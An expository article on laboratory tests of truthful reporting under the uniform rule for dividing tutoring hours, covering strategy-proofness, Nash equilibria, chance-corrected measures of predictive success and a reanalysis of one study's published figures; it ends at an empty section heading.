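# Nash equilibrium and truthful reporting in mechanism-design experiments

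## What a reporting game is and what theory predicts

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to make group decisions when each participant privately knows some of the relevant facts. A *mechanism* is a rule that turns people's messages into an outcome, such as bids into a sale, ballots into a winner, or ranked lists of schools into school places. In a *direct-revelation mechanism*, the message is a report of one's own preferences. People can misreport, so the designer has to work out what they will report once they know how the rule uses their answers.

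Under some rules the truth is always a person's safest report, and game theory predicts that people will tell it. A weaker prediction is that the reports will form a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can gain by changing their own report alone. Economists have tested both predictions in the laboratory since the 1980s and have often found reports that form a Nash equilibrium but are not truthful.

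### Two assistants and twenty hours

*Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (Brown, Stephenson and Velez, 2024) describes an instructor who must divide twenty hours of tutoring and twenty hours of grading between two teaching assistants. Each assistant will work twenty hours in total, so the split of the tutoring also determines the split of the grading. Each assistant has an ideal number of tutoring hours, called the *peak*, and likes an assignment less the further it lies from the peak on either side. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. The instructor does not know the peaks and asks each assistant to report theirs.

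The two numbers will rarely add up to twenty. Scaling them in proportion would fix this, but it gives the assistants a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the peaks are 17 and 5. Truthful reports sum to 22, and scaling gives the assistants about 15.5 and 4.5 hours. If the other reports truthfully, the assistant who wants 17 can report 20 and get 16, and the one who wants 5 can report 6 and get 5.2. Each ends up closer to their peak. If both exaggerate, they get about 15.4 and 4.6 hours, nearly the same as under truthful reporting, and the instructor learns neither peak.

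In the laboratory two subjects take the assistants' places. The experimenter assigns each of them a peak, a whole number from 0 to 20, and pays according to the distance between that peak and the amount the subject receives:

payoff = 20 − |amount − peak|

A subject with peak 5 earns 20 for receiving 5 hours, and 17 for receiving either 2 or 8. The constant 20 ensures that no one loses money. Because the experimenter assigned the peak, they know that a report of 8 is false and can compute what each of the other twenty possible reports would have earned. Outside the laboratory, an observer who sees an assistant ask for 8 hours cannot tell whether 8 is the assistant's ideal. The method assumes that subjects want only the money. Someone who dislikes lying, or who cares what the partner earns, has preferences that the experimenter did not assign.

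### The uniform rule

Brown and colleagues' subjects played under the *uniform rule*, which removes the incentive to exaggerate. The rule divides twenty hours between two people, starting from an equal split of ten each. If their reports add up to twenty, both get what they reported. If the total is more than twenty, a person who reported ten or less gets that amount and the other takes the remainder. If the total is less than twenty, a person who reported ten or more gets that amount and the other takes the remainder. If both reported more than ten, or both reported less, each gets ten.

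Moulin (2017), in *One-dimensional mechanism design*, reaches the same rule in a different way, by moving each person from the equal split towards their reported peak, keeping the gains as even as possible, and stopping at the peak. *Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints* (2026) also describes gains as moves away from an equal split.

For two people all of this fits in one line. Write r1 and r2 for the two reports. Then

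person 1 receives the median of r1, 20 − r2 and 10,

and person 2 receives the rest. The median is the middle one of the three numbers. The term 20 − r2 is what person 2's report would leave over for person 1.

If the reports are 17 and 5, the three numbers are 17, 15 and 10, so person 1 receives 15 hours and person 2 receives 5. The reports total two hours too many, and person 1, who asked for more than ten, gets two fewer than requested. If the reports are 3 and 13, the numbers are 3, 7 and 10, so person 1 receives 7 hours and person 2 receives 13. The reports total four hours too few, and person 1, who asked for less than ten, gets the extra four. If the reports are 3 and 4, the numbers are 3, 16 and 10, and each person receives ten hours, which is more than either asked for.

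### Why the true peak is never worse

Person 2's report limits person 1's amount to the range between 20 − r2 and 10, whatever person 1 reports. Within that range, the median formula gives person 1 the amount closest to r1. If person 1 reports their true peak, they therefore get the available amount closest to it. A false report can at best get them the same amount.

A *best response* is a report that gives a person at least as high a payoff as any other, given what the others report. When person 2 reports 5, person 1's report can produce any outcome from 10 to 15 hours. If person 1's peak is 17, the best of these is 15 hours. Every whole-number report from 15 to 20 produces that outcome, so all six are best responses, although only 17 is truthful.

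A *dominant strategy* is a report that is a best response whatever the others report. It can tie with other reports but never does worse. A rule is *strategy-proof* if reporting the truth is a dominant strategy for everyone, and the argument above shows that the uniform rule is strategy-proof. The payoffs of a person with peak 5 show how often the truth only ties with another report. Brown and colleagues compare reports of 4 and 5, and the last row adds a report of 10.

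| Own report | Partner reports 0–10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 19 |
| 5 (true) | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Shading the report from 5 to 4 lowers the subject's payoff only if the partner reports 16 or more, and then by a single point. A subject could play many rounds without losing anything from this small lie. Moulin points out that anyone who requests the equal share is guaranteed to get it, so reporting 10 always yields exactly ten hours. Reporting 10 loses more than shading does when the partner's report is high, but loses nothing when it is low.

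Under strategy-proof rules in general, the others' reports determine which outcomes a person can get, and the rule then picks the best of these outcomes according to the person's reported preferences. *Strategy-Proofness Made Simpler* proposes explaining such rules to participants in these terms, to help more of them see why reporting truthfully is optimal.

The uniform rule is also the only division rule that is strategy-proof, efficient and anonymous, as Sprumont (1991) proved in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*. Efficiency means that when the peaks add up to more than the total, nobody gets more than their peak, and when they add up to less, nobody gets less. Anonymity means that swapping two people's preferences swaps their shares. Other rules meet two of these requirements but not the third. Always splitting equally is strategy-proof and anonymous but not efficient.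 Scaling in proportion is efficient and anonymous, but people can gain by exaggerating, as described above. Serving people in a fixed queue is strategy-proof and efficient but not anonymous, because it favours whoever is at the front.

The median form comes from voting. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied voters with single-peaked preferences who choose one point on a line. He showed that every strategy-proof, anonymous and efficient voting rule takes the median of the reported peaks and some fixed ballots, with fewer fixed ballots than voters. Splitting twenty hours between two people also means choosing one point, person 1's hours. Person 1 votes for r1, and person 2 in effect votes for 20 − r2. The single fixed ballot is at 10, the only position that treats the two people alike.

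### Equilibria without truth

A *report profile* consists of one report from each player. A *Nash equilibrium* is a report profile in which every report is a best response to the others. Under a strategy-proof rule, telling the truth is a best response to whatever the others report, so the profile in which everyone tells the truth is always an equilibrium, though there may be others.

In the earlier example with peaks of 17 and 5, suppose both people report 10. With person 2's report fixed at 10, person 1 receives the median of r1, 10 and 10, which is 10 for every possible r1. Person 2 cannot change the equal split either. Neither can gain by changing their report, even to the truth, so the two false reports are an equilibrium. The payoffs are 13 and 15, lower than the 18 and 20 they get when both tell the truth. Brown and colleagues note that reporting 10 regardless of one's peak is an equilibrium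 whatever the players know about each other's preferences.

There are equilibria in between. In one, person 1 reports 12, person 2 reports 8, and each gets the amount they reported. Person 1 would like more than 12 but can't get it given person 2's report, and person 2 would like fewer than 8 but can't get that given person 1's report. Neither person is therefore hurt by their own false report, given the other's.

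Bochet and Tumennasan proved in 2020 that this pattern is general, as Kurashita (2026) recounts in *The lattice structure of the crawler*. The uniform rule's equilibrium outcomes range from equal division at the bottom to the *target outcome* at the top, which is the outcome the rule would choose if everyone reported truthfully. Everyone likes the target outcome at least as well as any other equilibrium outcome, so no one has reason to prefer an equilibrium in which people misreport.

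Other strategy-proof rules lack this feature. Under *top trading cycles*, a rule for swapping objects that people already own, each person points to the owner of the object they like best, and everyone in a closed loop trades. In a three-person example from Kurashita, one person keeps their own object when everyone reports truthfully. In another equilibrium, that person gets their favourite object and the other two are worse off than under truthful reporting.

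Whether false reports spoil the outcome depends partly on whether the rule is *non-bossy*, meaning that nobody can change the outcome without changing their own payoff. Velez and Brown (2026), in *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium*, define this property by comparing each lie with the truth. The uniform rule meets their definition. A truthful person already receives the available amount closest to their peak, so a lie that changes the split must move them further away on the same side and lower their payoff. But two different lies can produce different splits and the same payoff. For example, if a person's peak is 12 and their partner reports 5, reports of 11 and 13 lead to different splits but both pay 19.

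A sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid is strategy-proof but bossy. If the object is worth 10 to one bidder and 5 to the other, the loser can raise their bid from 5 to 8. The winner then pays 3 more, and the loser still gets nothing and pays nothing.

In the two-person uniform game, non-bossiness means that one truthful report can be enough to reach the target outcome. Suppose person 2 reports truthfully and person 1 best responds with a lie. The lie gives person 1 the same payoff as the truth would have, and under a non-bossy rule an equal payoff implies the same outcome as if both had reported truthfully.

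### Two separate questions

An experimenter can check whether two reports are best responses to each other and whether they are true. The following profiles all come from two players with peaks 17 and 5, for whom the target outcome is 15 and 5 hours.

| Reports | Hours received | Payoffs | True reports | Nash equilibrium? | Target outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17, 5 | 15, 5 | 18, 20 | both | yes | yes |
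| 20, 5 | 15, 5 | 18, 20 | one | yes | yes |
| 12, 8 | 12, 8 | 15, 17 | none | yes | no |
| 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 13, 15 | none | yes | no |
| 17, 8 | 12, 8 | 15, 17 | one | no | no |
| 15, 3 | 15, 5 | 18, 20 | none | no | yes |

Reports of 12 and 8 lead to the same hours and pay as reports of 17 and 8. Only the first pair is an equilibrium, even though both of its reports are false. When person 1 truthfully reports 17, person 2 could get their ideal 5 hours by reporting 5 instead of 8. Reports of 15 and 3 are also both false, and they reach the target outcome by luck. They are not an equilibrium, because person 1 could have received 17 hours by reporting 17.

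So an experimenter cannot infer that people are honest from a high rate of equilibrium play, or that pairs are in equilibrium from a fair number of honest reports. If both members of a pair report truthfully, the pair is in equilibrium, but only because the rule is strategy-proof. Under proportional scaling, which is not strategy-proof, truthful reports of 17 and 5 gave both assistants a reason to exaggerate.

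The theoretical case for expecting truthful reports, rather than just any equilibrium, depends on players being unsure what their partner will report. A subject with peak 17 who is certain that the partner will report 5 has six equally good reports, from 15 to 20, and no monetary reason to pick the true one. A small chance that the partner will report 1 instead makes 17 the best report. If the partner does report 1, the subject can move the outcome as high as 19, so a report of 17 earns the full 20, while reports of 15 and 20 each earn 18. Brown and colleagues show more generally that once a player expects some noise in the partner's behaviour, the true peak is the only report that maximises expected payoff. Their subjects saw both peaks before reporting, which made the partner's report easier to guess and so weakened this reason for telling the truth.

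## How equilibrium play and truthful reports are counted

Suppose six pairs of subjects with peaks 17 and 5 submit the six report profiles in the table above. Four of the twelve reports are true (33%), and one of the six pairs has two true reports (17%). Ten of the twelve reports are best responses to the partner's report (83%), four of the six pairs are in equilibrium (67%), and three reach the target outcome (50%). Brown and colleagues publish all five measures for their subjects.

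| Measure | Unit | In the example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful-report rate | person | 33% | why people told the truth, and what their lies cost |
| Truthful-profile share | group | 17% | the difference between one true report and none |
| Best-response rate | person | 83% | whether the report was true, and whether it was luck |
| Equilibrium share | group | 67% | which equilibrium the group reached |
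| Target-outcome share | group | 50% | whether anyone could have gained by changing their report |

A subject may report the truth after working out that it is a dominant strategy, or just because the peak is the number on the screen. Guillen and Veszteg (2019), who study school-choice experiments, connect truth-telling with focal points, which are answers people choose because they stand out. The truthful-report rate also does not show how truthful reports are distributed across subjects. A rate of one third could mean that a third of the subjects told the truth in every round, or that all of them told it in a third of the rounds.

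The group measures depend on group size. If each person tells the truth 80% of the time, independently of the others, 64% of pairs are fully truthful but only 11% of ten-person groups are. Larger groups can therefore have a lower truthful-profile share even when their members are just as honest.

Some of the measures constrain each other. Under a strategy-proof rule the best-response rate is at least as high as the truthful-report rate, and the equilibrium share is at least as high as the truthful-profile share. In two-person games the best-response rate, b, also sets limits on the equilibrium share:

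2b − 1 ≤ equilibrium share ≤ b

The share is at its lower limit when no pair has more than one member who fails to best respond, as in the six-pair example, and at its upper limit when both members fail in every pair that has a failure.

### What random reports would achieve

Each subject in the uniform-rule experiment has 21 possible reports, so a pair can produce 21 × 21 = 441 report profiles. The *chance share* of a prediction is the fraction of those profiles that satisfy it, which is also the rate at which two people picking reports at random would satisfy it. Hildebrand, Laing and Rosenthal, who developed measures for judging predictions of this type, point out that a prediction is easier to get right the more outcomes it allows. They use equilibrium play as one example.

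Under the uniform rule, the chance share of equilibrium depends heavily on the peaks. With peaks of 3 and 4, both people want less than half of the twenty hours, so the target outcome is ten hours each. If both report 10 or less, each gets ten hours, and neither can get fewer by changing their report, because a partner who reports 10 or less leaves them with at least ten. All 11 × 11 = 121 of these profiles are therefore equilibria. There are no others, because if one person reports more than 10, the partner's best response is a low report that leaves the first person with more than ten hours, and the first person would then rather lower their own report.

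Equilibria thus make up 27.4% of the profiles. The target outcome, ten hours each, is more common because it also results when both people report 10 or more. That adds 120 profiles, none of them equilibria, for a total of 241 (54.6%). Only one profile in 441 (0.2%) is fully truthful.

Random reports are also often best responses. The following table counts them for the person with peak 3.

| Partner reports | Best responses for peak 3 | Cases |
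|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | 0 to 10 | 110 |
| 10 | all 21 reports | 21 |
| 11 to 17 | ten reports against 11, falling to four against 17 | 49 |
| 18 to 20 | only 3 | 3 |

In total, 183 of the 441 cases are best responses, so a subject who chose at random against a random partner would best respond 41.5% of the time and tell the truth one time in 21, or 4.8%.

### When the peaks lie on opposite sides of ten

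With peaks 13 and 3, the target outcome is 13 hours for the first person and 7 for the second. There are 31 equilibria, or 7.0% of the profiles:

- In eight of them the first person reports 13 and the second reports anything from 0 to 7. These give the target outcome.
- In 21 of them both people get ten hours. Either the first person reports 10 and the second reports 10 or more, or the second reports 10 and the first reports less than 10.
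- The remaining two are the reports (12, 8) and (11, 9), in which both people get what they ask for.

Seven other profiles give the target outcome but are not equilibria. In these, the second person reports exactly 7 and the first reports more than 13. If the reports are 14 and 7, for example, the second person gets 7 hours, but by reporting 6 they could get 6 hours, which is closer to their peak of 3.

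Brown and colleagues used six pairs of peaks. The next table shows the number of profiles, counted from the definitions, and the equilibrium shares that Brown and colleagues published.

| Peaks | Equilibria | Chance share | Printed share | Profiles with target outcome | Chance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 121 | 27.4% | 27.4% | 241 | 54.6% |
| 15, 16 | 121 | 27.4% | 27.4% | 241 | 54.6% |
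| 16, 4 | 35 | 7.9% | 7.9% | 9 | 2.0% |
| 13, 3 | 31 | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15 | 3.4% |
| 5, 17 | 31 | 7.0% | 8.2% | 11 | 2.5% |
| 9, 11 | 40 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 19 | 4.3% |
| Mean | 63.2 | 14.3% | 14.8% | 89.3 | 20.3% |

Two of the printed shares are too high. For peaks 13 and 3, a share of 8.6% corresponds to 38 profiles, but the definitions give 31. The extra profiles are probably the seven, such as (14, 7), that reach the target outcome without being equilibria. For peaks 5 and 17, a share of 8.2% corresponds to 36 profiles, but the definitions again give 31. Five profiles there, including the reports of 15 and 3 in the six-pair example, reach the target outcome even though the person with peak 17 could gain by changing their report.

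If Brown and colleagues classified their subjects' reports the same way, the equilibrium shares they observed for these two pairs of peaks may be too high, though probably only slightly. Each pair came up 52 times, so one misclassified profile would change a share by about two percentage points.

Other printed figures are also inconsistent. The table of these shares gives an overall figure of 11.8%, but its rows average 14.8%. The appendix gives 3.4%, 2.5%, 2.5% and 4.5% for the last four pairs of peaks. All four are too low, since the 21 equilibria with equal division alone make up 4.8% of the profiles. These numbers come from the April 2024 version. CitEc's citation profile of Daniel Graydon Stephenson lists a 2026 journal version in *Economic Theory*, and anyone who relies on the printed shares should check them against it.

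The enumeration also shows why individual best-response rates are a poor guide to how often pairs reach equilibrium. Brown and colleagues square their subjects' overall best-response rate of 71.3%, which gives 50.8%, and note that this is close to the share of pairs that reached the target outcome. Squaring assumes that partners' successes are independent. With peaks 3 and 4, random players would best respond 41.5% and 40.8% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives 16.9%, well below the true equilibrium share of 27.4%, because two low reports are good replies to each other. With peaks 13 and 3, the individual rates are 37.4% and 41.5%, and their product is 15.5%, more than twice the true share of 7.0%.

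How often random play would result in an equilibrium also varies between mechanisms. *Secure Implementation Experiments* compares two strategy-proof mechanisms, one with many Nash equilibria and the other with only one. Random play would result in an equilibrium more often under the first, so the raw equilibrium shares are not comparable.

### Two ways to correct for chance

A researcher can subtract the chance share from the observed rate or divide the observed rate by it, and the choice can determine which prediction looks better. The rates that Brown and colleagues observed over all six pairs of peaks compare with chance as follows.

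| Prediction | Observed | Chance | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both people report the truth | 14.1% | 0.2% | 13.9 points | 62 |
| The reports form an equilibrium | 47.4% | 14.3% | 33.1 points | 3.3 |

Equilibrium does better by the difference, and truth-telling does far better by the ratio.

The difference, m = r − a, is a standard measure in experimental economics called *predictive success*. Here r is the hit rate, the fraction of observations that fit the prediction, and a is the area, the fraction of possible outcomes that the prediction allows. Selten and Krischker introduced the measure in 1983. Selten's *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success* (discussion paper 1989, journal article 1991) compares it with the ratio r/a and with (r − a)/(1 − a), which gives the improvement over chance as a fraction of the largest improvement possible.

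One of Selten's tests was to ask what kind of theory scores best on each measure. Suppose a researcher knows how often each of the 441 profiles occurs and can choose which ones to predict. Adding a profile to the prediction raises r by that profile's frequency and a by 1/441. The researcher therefore maximises r − a by predicting every profile with a frequency above 1/441 and leaving out those with a lower frequency.

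The ratio equals 441 times the average frequency of the predicted profiles, so a researcher maximises it by predicting only the most common profile. The third measure equals one minus 441 times the average frequency of the profiles left out, so the researcher maximises it by predicting every profile except the rarest. Selten also proved that only the difference, or a rescaling of it that preserves the ranking, meets a set of plausible requirements for such a measure.

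That is a good reason to use the difference when comparing theories, but the ratio is still useful for judging a single, very precise prediction. Two people reporting at random would both tell the truth about once in 441 tries, while pairs of subjects did so about once in seven.

The two predictions in the table also overlap, since every truthful profile is an equilibrium. Excluding the truthful profiles leaves the equilibria with at least one false report. These made up 33.3% of the observed profiles, about 2.4 times the 14.1% expected from random play.

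A small excess over chance can make a theory look better than it is. *Theory as data compression* (2026) gives an example from an experiment in which each subject's choices could follow one of eight patterns. One model allowed only one of these patterns, and 13 of 96 subjects followed it. The model's hit rate was 13.5%, and its area, the share of possible patterns it allowed, was 12.5%. Its predictive success, which is the hit rate minus the area, was about one percentage point.

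Beating the chance share is weak evidence that people reason strategically, because confused people do not pick numbers at random. Two subjects who always ask for the equal share would be in equilibrium in every round, whatever their peaks. With peaks 3 and 4, any two reports of 10 or less are an equilibrium. A pair with only the vague idea that someone who wants little should report a low number would therefore score 100%, against a chance share of 27.4%.

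### Best responses to reports that subjects have not seen

Brown and colleagues judge each report against what the partner actually reported. In the basic version of the game, the two people report at the same time, so each must guess the other's report. Suppose a subject with peak 13 expects the partner to report 7. Any report from 13 to 20 would then give the subject 13 hours, and the subject reports 16. If the partner in fact reports 3, the subject receives 16 hours, and Brown and colleagues count this as a failure to best respond, even though 16 was optimal given what the subject believed.

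When the partner reports 10, all 21 reports are best responses, so even a subject who has not read the instructions counts as best responding. A high best-response rate can therefore reflect accurate guesses about partners' reports, partners' reports that make many responses optimal, or both.

A researcher could instead ask subjects what they expect others to report and check whether their own reports are best responses to those expectations. A second test is whether a subject's report would have earned the most on average against all the other subjects' reports. Under the uniform rule, this second test tends to be much stricter. If partners' reports vary enough, only the true peak passes it, and the best-response rate becomes the truthful-report rate. Neither test measures how many points a mistake loses, so a loss of one point counts the same as a loss of ten.

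In a variant where one person reports first, Brown and colleagues use a belief-based standard for the first mover. They ask whether the report would be optimal if the second mover then maximised their own payoff. Second movers did so about 85% of the time, so a first mover could reasonably believe they would.

### Near misses and long sequences

All five measures are all-or-nothing. A subject with peak 13 who reports 12 counts as untruthful, and so does one who reports 0. The average distance between reports and peaks would distinguish them. For equilibrium, a researcher can measure the most that either person could have gained by changing only their own report. With peaks 13 and 3, the reports (14, 7) miss equilibrium by one point. The reports (20, 7) lead to the same hours but miss by four, because the second person could have received exactly 3 hours by reporting 3.

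Counting near misses as successes makes the prediction easier to satisfy by chance. For example, peaks of 9 and 11 add up to twenty, so the only efficient outcome gives both people their peak. Brown and colleagues found that 36.5% of pairs reached this outcome and 96.2% came within one hour of it. But equal division is also within one hour of it, and more than half of all report profiles lead to equal division. Allowing the one-hour margin therefore raises the share expected by chance from 4.3% to 62.8%, and predictive success barely changes, from 32 to 33 percentage points.

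When a mechanism asks for several decisions, the measured rate also depends on whether researchers count single decisions or whole paths of play. Brown and colleagues tested a clock version of the uniform rule, in which the assignment moves one hour at a time and each person decides at every step whether to stop. Subjects chose the action that fits their peak in 67.8% of single decisions, but did so throughout only 45.7% of whole paths. The rate for paths is lower because the chance of at least one mistake grows with each step. Someone with an independent 90% chance of getting each step right completes seven steps without an error only 48% of the time.

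The rate for single decisions also depends on earlier mistakes, because they affect which decisions are recorded. When either person stops the clock, the later decisions never happen, and when someone moves in the wrong direction, the experiment records decisions that a person following their peak would never face. The rate for whole paths can be too high, because a partner who stops early may hide an error that the subject was about to make. Brown and colleagues therefore treat this rate as an upper limit on dominant-strategy play.

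### How many independent observations there are

In the basic version of the game, 52 subjects played twelve rounds each, producing 624 reports and 312 report profiles. The number of independent observations is much smaller, because someone who shades their report in one round will probably do it again in the next. People also learn from their partners, who have learned from earlier partners.

The matching procedure strengthened these links. Brown and colleagues ran three sessions with 14 subjects and one with ten, and divided the subjects in each session into two halves. In each round, every subject was matched with a random person from the other half. Subjects in the larger sessions had seven possible partners over twelve rounds, so everyone met at least one person more than once. One subject who never changes their report can therefore affect the results of many others. If someone reports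 10 in every round, for example, whatever each partner reports is a best response.

A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If n observations come in sessions of m observations each, and any two observations from the same session have correlation ρ, the data are about as informative as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent observations. The four sessions average 78 report profiles. With a correlation of only 0.05, chosen here for illustration, the 312 profiles would be worth about 64 independent ones. The standard error of an equilibrium share of 47.4% would then be 6.2 percentage points, where a calculation that ignored the sessions would give 2.8.

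Brown and colleagues allow for correlation within sessions in their regressions. That is the right approach, but the usual correction tends to understate uncertainty when there are few sessions, and they had 14 across all the versions they tested. For their analysis of single decisions in the clock version, which had five sessions, they resampled whole sessions. Treating each session as one observation is the most cautious alternative, but with four sessions it leaves very little statistical power. Even if all four deviate from a benchmark in the same direction, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.125.

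## What subjects did under the uniform rule

In October 2017, 52 students at Texas A&M University played the basic version of the uniform-rule game for Brown and colleagues. Both students in a pair saw both peaks and reported at the same time. Each student picked a number from 0 to 20 by moving a mouse, and the cursor's position when time ran out became the report. Students changed partners after every round.

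Every student faced the same six pairs of peaks in the same order during the first six rounds, then faced them again with the two peaks swapped in the last six. For example, a student who had peak 16 against a partner's 4 in round three had peak 4 against a partner's 16 in round nine. Each student earned their average payoff over the twelve rounds in dollars, plus $10 for taking part, so losing one point in one round cost about eight cents.

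The students reported their true peak 35.3% of the time, and both members told the truth in 14.1% of pairs. Yet 71.3% of the reports were best responses to the partner's report. Brown and colleagues counted 47.4% of the pairs as being at a Nash equilibrium, and 48.7% as getting the target outcome.

Because the truth is always a best response under this rule, these rates also show how many false reports lost the student no points. About 35% of reports were true, 36% were false but lost no points, and 29% were false and lost at least one point. Most of the false reports were far from the peak. The average distance from the peak was 2.8 hours for all reports and 4.3 hours for false ones. Random reports would have averaged 6.6 hours.

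The averages combine very different results for the six pairs of peaks.

| Peaks | True reports | Both true | Best responses | Equilibrium | Chance share | Target outcome | Chance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 24.0% | 7.7% | 76.9% | 67.3% | 27.4% | 78.8% | 54.6% |
| 15, 16 | 26.9% | 9.6% | 87.5% | 80.8% | 27.4% | 86.5% | 54.6% |
| 16, 4 | 45.2% | 23.1% | 63.5% | 28.8% | 7.9% | 26.9% | 2.0% |
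| 13, 3 | 38.5% | 13.5% | 70.2% | 44.2% | 7.0% | 42.3% | 3.4% |
| 5, 17 | 22.1% | 9.6% | 61.5% | 23.1% | 7.0% | 21.2% | 2.5% |
| 9, 11 | 54.8% | 21.2% | 68.3% | 40.4% | 9.1% | 36.5% | 4.3% |
| All | 35.3% | 14.1% | 71.3% | 47.4% | 14.3% | 48.7% | 20.3% |

### When the target is equal division

With peaks of 3 and 4, or 15 and 16, the target outcome is ten hours each. Between 67% and 81% of pairs reached an equilibrium at these peaks, while 8% to 10% were fully truthful. Any two reports on the correct side of ten form an equilibrium, so a student did not need to find a particular number.

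Some students reported on the wrong side of 10 hours. With peaks of 3 and 4, eleven of the 52 pairs failed to get equal division, which can only happen when one person reports less than 10 and the other more. Six other pairs got equal division without being in equilibrium, so at least one person in each had asked for more than 10. At least 17 of the 104 students who wanted 3 or 4 hours therefore asked for more than 10. These peaks came up in the first round, which may explain some of the errors. With peaks of 15 and 16, at least ten reports were below 10 hours.

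Pairs that missed equal division usually wasted no points. When the peaks are 3 and 4, the pair earns 27 points in total under any split that gives each student at least their peak, so an uneven split only moves points from one student to the other. All but one of the 104 pairs with peaks of 3 and 4 or 15 and 16 reached an efficient split. This is a weak test of the students, though, because random reports would produce an efficient split 94% of the time with peaks of 3 and 4 and 91% with peaks of 15 and 16.

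When the peaks lie on opposite sides of ten, the equilibrium share drops to between 23% and 44%. Brown and colleagues attribute much of this variation to the size of the equilibrium sets, since far fewer profiles are equilibria at these peaks. Subtracting the shares expected by chance only partly supports this explanation, because the equilibrium share still exceeds chance by an average of 47 percentage points when the target is equal division and 26 when it is not.

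Students reported truthfully more often when both people could have exactly what they wanted. This was possible when the peaks were 16 and 4 or 9 and 11, since each pair adds up to twenty. Half of all reports were true at those peaks, compared with 28% at the other four, probably because the students could see both peaks and noticed that their interests didn't conflict. The rule made truthful reporting a dominant strategy in every round, but many students reported truthfully only when doing so visibly gave both people their ideal.

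### Why the mistakes spoil so many pairs

If partners' reports were independent and the peaks made no difference, both members of a pair would tell the truth 0.353² = 12.4% of the time. Both did so 14.1% of the time. Squaring the truth-telling rate separately for each pair of peaks and then averaging gives 13.9%, so differences between the peaks account for nearly all of the gap, and truthful students were paired with each other no more often than chance would predict.

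The squared best-response rate (50.8%) is close to the share of pairs in equilibrium (47.4%) only because differences in opposite directions offset each other in the average. Pairs were in equilibrium more often than the squared rates predict when the target was equal division, and less often at the other peaks. With peaks 5 and 17, for instance, the squared rate is 37.9%, but only 23.1% of pairs were in equilibrium.

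The shortfall arises because two partners rarely made costly mistakes in the same round, so nearly every such mistake kept a different pair out of equilibrium. Converting the published percentages into numbers of pairs gives 137 pairs that missed equilibrium when the peaks were on opposite sides of ten. In 132 of them, only one of the two students could have gained by changing their report.

Under the uniform rule, often only one student in a pair makes a mistake while the other is best responding. Suppose two students divide 20 hours, their peaks are 16 and 4, and they report 12 and 4. The first student gets 12 hours but could have had 16 by reporting truthfully. The second gets 8 and could not get fewer with any report, because the first asked for only 12. The second student is therefore best responding but still loses four points because of the first student's error.

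Brown and colleagues printed chance shares that are too high for two pairs of peaks, and the same arithmetic limits how far they could have overcounted equilibria there. Every pair of reports out of equilibrium contains at least one report that is not a best response, so there cannot be more of these pairs than of these reports. With peaks 5 and 17 there were 40 of each, so the equilibrium count cannot be too high. With peaks 13 and 3 it can be too high by at most two pairs. Both limits assume that Brown and colleagues counted the best responses correctly.

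### Wrong equilibrium or no equilibrium

A pair of subjects can miss the target outcome by reaching an equilibrium with a different outcome or by not reaching an equilibrium. For four of the six pairs of peaks, the published percentages are enough to count each kind of miss exactly. With peaks 3 and 4, or 15 and 16, every equilibrium gives the target outcome. With peaks that add to 20, every profile that gives the target outcome is an equilibrium, because both subjects get their ideal amount. The table shows the number of subject pairs out of 52.

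| Peaks | Both reports true | Other equilibrium with target outcome | Equilibrium with another outcome | Target outcome without equilibrium | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 4 | 31 | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| 15, 16 | 5 | 37 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 16, 4 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 37 |
| 9, 11 | 11 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 31 |

Of the 89 pairs that missed the target outcome under the uniform rule, 86 were not in equilibrium. With peaks 16 and 4, one pair in 52 (1.9%) reached an equilibrium with the wrong outcome, compared with 5.9% expected from random reports. With peaks 9 and 11, the rate was 3.8%, compared with 4.8% for random reports. For the other two peak combinations, the totals show only that this happened at least once in each.

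A common worry about strategy-proof rules is that people will coordinate on a bad equilibrium. In these counts, the students hardly ever did so in the cases where the split is known. They almost always either reached the target outcome or reached one that a student would have wanted to change by reporting differently.

Brown and colleagues write that play often resembled equilibria in which people use dominated reports, meaning reports that never do better than the truth and sometimes do worse. That description fits some peaks much better than others. Of the 104 pairs in equilibrium with at least one false report, 68 had peaks of either 3 and 4 or 15 and 16. With peaks of 16 and 4, both reports were truthful in 12 of the 15 equilibria. The other three equilibria made up 5.8% of pairs with those peaks, slightly less than the 7.7% that random reports would produce.

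### One truthful report and one best response

Because the uniform rule is non-bossy, a pair reaches the target outcome even if only one member is truthful, as long as the other best responds. If the peaks are 16 and 4 and the second student truthfully reports 4, the first can report anything from 16 to 20 and the split is still 16 and 4.

In the experiment, pairs in which exactly one student told the truth often failed to reach the target outcome. Only two of 23 such pairs reached it with peaks 16 and 4, and eight of 35 did with peaks 9 and 11. If every partner of a truthful student had best responded, the share of pairs reaching the target outcome would have been 67% instead of 27% with peaks 16 and 4, and 88% instead of 37% with peaks 9 and 11.

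The direction of the false reports explains the failures. Against a truthful partner, a student with a peak of 16 hours loses nothing by reporting 18 or 20, but gets only 14 hours by reporting 14. So in 21 of the 23 pairs, the student who misreported had asked for an amount on the equal-split side of their peak. The uniform rule removes the incentive to exaggerate, but these students asked for too moderate an amount.

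Brown and colleagues also counted reports that rule out an efficient split whatever the partner does. When the peaks are 16 and 4, for example, a report of 10 forces equal division and cuts the pair's total from 40 points to 28. Such reports are possible only when the peaks lie on opposite sides of 10, and they made up 39.4% of reports in those cases. Pairs with peaks of 16 and 4 earned 83.8% of the efficient total on average, a loss of about 6.5 points.

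The amount students stood to lose from a mistake does not seem to have determined how often they made one. With peaks 9 and 11, each student loses only one point under equal division, so they had little reason to take care. With peaks 16 and 4, each loses six points, or fifty cents, yet even fewer pairs reached the target outcome.

### How the equilibria are ranked

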